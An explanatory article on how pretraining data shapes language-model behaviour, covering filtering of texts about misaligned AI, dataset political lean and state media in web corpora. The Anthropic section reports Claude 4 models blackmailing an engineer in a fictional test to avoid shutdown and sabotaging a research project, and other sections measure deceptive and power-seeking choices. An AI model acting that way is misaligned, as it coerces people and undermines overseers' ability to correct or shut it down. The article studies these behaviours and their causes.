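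Post-training also narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. On the article questions, the gap fell from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instructions. The filtered model's rate hardly changed. The safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous material, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test. Post-training aimed at those behaviors might have narrowed the gap further.

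Training on misaligned-AI documents didn't consistently make the model worse, and the effect seems to depend on when in training the documents appear. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model that had trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the filtered model. The team compares this with the experiment in which 4chan posts in the pretraining data made toxicity easier to suppress later. But when the team added misaligned-AI documents only in the later stage, the rate on article questions after post-training was 42% to 47%, worse than for the unfiltered model. The team has no clear explanation for why timing would matter.

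### What the blocklist wrongly removed

The blocklist removed much more than stories about dangerous machines. To design it, Tice and colleagues labeled 529 documents, of which 230 showed misaligned AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. Because they tuned the list on these documents, its recall on them is weak evidence of its recall on the web. They don't report the list's precision.

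The flagged pages were mainly about science, software, biology, ecology, the military and government. "Machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers. A single use of "transformer" is enough to flag a page, so the list would presumably also flag a power company's page about electrical transformers. The negative terms include the noun "goals", so the list could flag a school newsletter that mentions a robot in one paragraph and football goals in another.

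The team published three examples of removed documents. One reports on a public meeting about military uses of AI, and another lists kinds of AI that ethical developers should avoid. The third is a podcast transcript, mostly an advertisement for a free course on professional networking, followed by a remark that humans would always fight an equally intelligent species. GPT-5.1 had screened these examples in a separate check, so a random sample would probably contain more irrelevant pages.

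Tice and colleagues deliberately favored recall over precision because they wanted to train a model on as little text about AI as possible. They say their list is probably unsuitable for commercial models. The filter removed favorable, neutral and hostile writing about AI, along with some unrelated science, which makes the result harder to interpret. The filtered model's choices may have differed because its training data contained fewer hostile portrayals of AI, or because it contained less information about AI in general.

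A personality test gives some support to the second explanation. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on undesirable traits such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy, although the same filter looked helpful on another test. The team thinks the filtered model poorly understood how an AI system should behave, and that this pushed its answers closer to chance.

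The team could help separate the explanations by training two more models. The first model's training data would exclude only the pages that portray AI negatively. The second's would instead exclude the same number of pages about science, software and the military that don't mention AI. If only the first model improved, the portrayals would be the likely cause.

The text that replaced the removed pages is a less likely explanation. The team filled the gap with random repeats of the remaining pages, which left 453.5 billion distinct tokens out of 500 billion. The model trained on the average page about 1.1 times, far below the about four passes at which repetition starts to become less useful. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

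### One run per model and two choices per question

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at about $35,000 each. Their error margins of one or two points cover changes in the wording and order of the options, but not variation between training runs. Gaps of 14 and 18 points are probably too large to be chance, but the team also found large differences it can't explain. For example, before post-training, the model trained on misaligned-AI documents throughout had a rate of 51% on the article questions, while the model given about a tenth as much of this kind of text, only in the later stage, had a rate of 67%.

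The unfiltered model's 45% is also close to the 50% that guessing would give. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% too, because the team asked every question with the options in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one answer position, but this can explain only part of the gap. If it had chosen the first option 60% of the time, that preference would explain about one of the 14 points.

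Answering a multiple-choice question is also very different from acting, but the models were too weak for tests in which an AI uses tools or works through a long task. The questions do have some validity, since models the team had made misaligned by other means chose the misaligned action more often. But the right answer is easy to spot. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model could therefore do well on this test and still misbehave when the right answer is less obvious.

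The starting instructions can affect a model's behavior as much as the filter does. Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, chose the misaligned action 44% of the time when given no description of its role, but 19% of the time when told it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

When the team fine-tuned four of its models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Neither filtering the pretraining data nor adding documents to it reliably prevented this.

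### Changing a model's expectations after pretraining

Anthropic has reported related evidence from larger models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in this test the model worked on its own with tools. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage a research project when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

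They then trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

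These results support adding good examples, but they don't show that a developer should remove bad ones, because Anthropic didn't filter the pretraining data. Stories about good behavior could reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so their success doesn't prove that science fiction caused it. It is also unclear why fiction worked better here than for Tice and colleagues. Two differences may explain it: Anthropic's models are more capable, and many of its stories describe the character's reasoning in detail. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't know which features a story needs.

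### Left- and right-leaning documents

A model's political opinions are harder to trace to its pretraining data, because no study has trained matching models with and without a political filter. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues audited the data behind three families of open models (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, 2025). They sampled English documents from six datasets, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

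| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

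The average ratio is about 3.2 to 1, but the two post-training datasets raise it. For the four pretraining datasets alone, it is about 2.1 to 1.

The audit doesn't compare any dataset before and after filtering, so it can't show whether filters cause the imbalance. Ceron and colleagues describe RefinedWeb and the Pile as the least curated of the four pretraining datasets, and those two have the higher ratios. This doesn't suggest that heavier filtering makes data more left-leaning, though the datasets also differ in their sources. Some filters may even make data less left-leaning, because LGBTQ rights are a more common topic in left-leaning documents and blocklists such as C4's remove many pages that mention gay people.

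To compare the data with the models' opinions, the team used 239 policy statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. The team collected 2,160 answers to each statement from every model, using many wordings, and combined these into a position on each of eight issues, such as migration and environmental protection.

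They also had GPT-5.4 mini label training documents that support or oppose a position on each issue. If *S* documents support it and *O* oppose it, the dataset's stance is

(*S* − *O*) ÷ (*S* + *O*),

which runs from −1 to 1. Across the eight issues, the models' stances and those of their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. The weakest result, 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, was not statistically significant.

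Ceron and colleagues say that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. In their results, the stances of the four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's opinions would probably match a dataset it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Each correlation is also based on only eight points. The models might favor environmental protection because their training data leans that way or because post-training encouraged it, though the Olmo model already leaned the same way before post-training. To measure the effect of the data, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different shares of left- and right-leaning text.

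### Errors in the political classifier

The left-right ratios depend on a classifier that makes errors. On a set of US news articles labeled by people, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it labeled most of those it missed as neutral. If it makes the same errors on web pages, the data leans further left than the table suggests.

But the classifier can also label neutral pages as political, and neutral pages are far more common on the web than in the news test. In that test, it labeled 14% of neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because it labeled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. If it mislabeled 2% of neutral pages, those pages would still make up about a third of the documents it labeled political. The ratio of left- to right-leaning documents would then depend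 heavily on which label the mislabeled pages tended to get.

The classifier did better in the team's second test, which used documents from the Allen Institute's training data. That test can't settle this question, because all 145 of its documents were left- or right-leaning.

The classifier's instructions also use American political categories. The classifier has to judge whether a document favors "Democratic/progressive" or "Republican/conservative" views, with examples such as "death tax" and "pro-choice". These categories may not fit a page about Indian or British politics, and the policy statements that the team gave the models come from Europe.

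Ceron and colleagues tried to confirm the imbalance without the classifier by counting documents from left- and right-leaning news outlets. In Dolma 3, left-leaning outlets supplied 85% of the matched documents. But the count included only documents that the classifier had labeled left or right, so it wasn't independent of the classifier. The list also had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, which made it likely that more of the matched documents would come from left-leaning outlets.

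### State media that passed FineWeb's filters

Political influence in training data can also come from governments. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) reported 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb2. They matched the web addresses in both datasets against a database of outlets that governments own, fund or control. About 58 million articles remain after removing repeated copies from different crawls.

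These articles probably pass because government news agencies usually publish ordinary prose, which FineWeb's filters favor, and the filters don't check who published a page. A classifier trained on a reference set might not do better, since the copy of GPT-3's filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores.

The database counts as "state media" both public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and outlets under government control, such as Russia's RT, so the label doesn't necessarily mean propaganda. In 2025 the database's maintainers moved the US agency that runs Voice of America from the independent group to the controlled one.

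Government-controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, all state media together fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise at the end of the period to publishers blocking web crawlers, which cut the number of pages from independent outlets several-fold. The main cause was therefore a change in what crawlers could collect rather than in what the filters removed.

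In some smaller languages, state media makes up much more of the data. It accounts for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 7.0% of Serbian pages in Latin script. In other languages, the outlets are independent public broadcasters, which supply 7.7% of Norwegian Nynorsk pages and 6.8% of Māori pages.

### What state media does to a model

Li's team tested how state media affects answers when a model retrieves the articles while answering, but not what a model learns from them in pretraining. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about pretraining in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, another open web dataset, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese documents, and up to 24% of documents that mentioned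 political leaders or institutions.

The team then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on such articles and asked it about Chinese politics. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answer to a question in Chinese was more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The project's interactive page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, describes a comparison with ordinary web text from CulturaX, which helps separate the effect of state media from the effect of extra training on web text.

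This is good evidence that state media can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much a filter would help. The model trained on a high concentration of the articles at the end of pretraining, whereas a normal dataset scatters them among billions of other pages. The timing may also matter, since before post-training, Tice's models responded most strongly to synthetic documents added late.

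Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models. Human raters who didn't know which answer was which found the Chinese-language answer more favorable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more models tended to favor its government in the country's main language. These patterns fit the experiment's results, but companies' post-training or other writing in those languages could also contribute.

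A developer could remove controlled outlets by web address, which would be simpler than classifying every page's politics. In English, this would remove less than 1% of the data. In Uyghur, where controlled outlets supply about 59% of the state-media pages, it would remove roughly a tenth of all the text, including whatever those outlets publish about sport, health and the weather.
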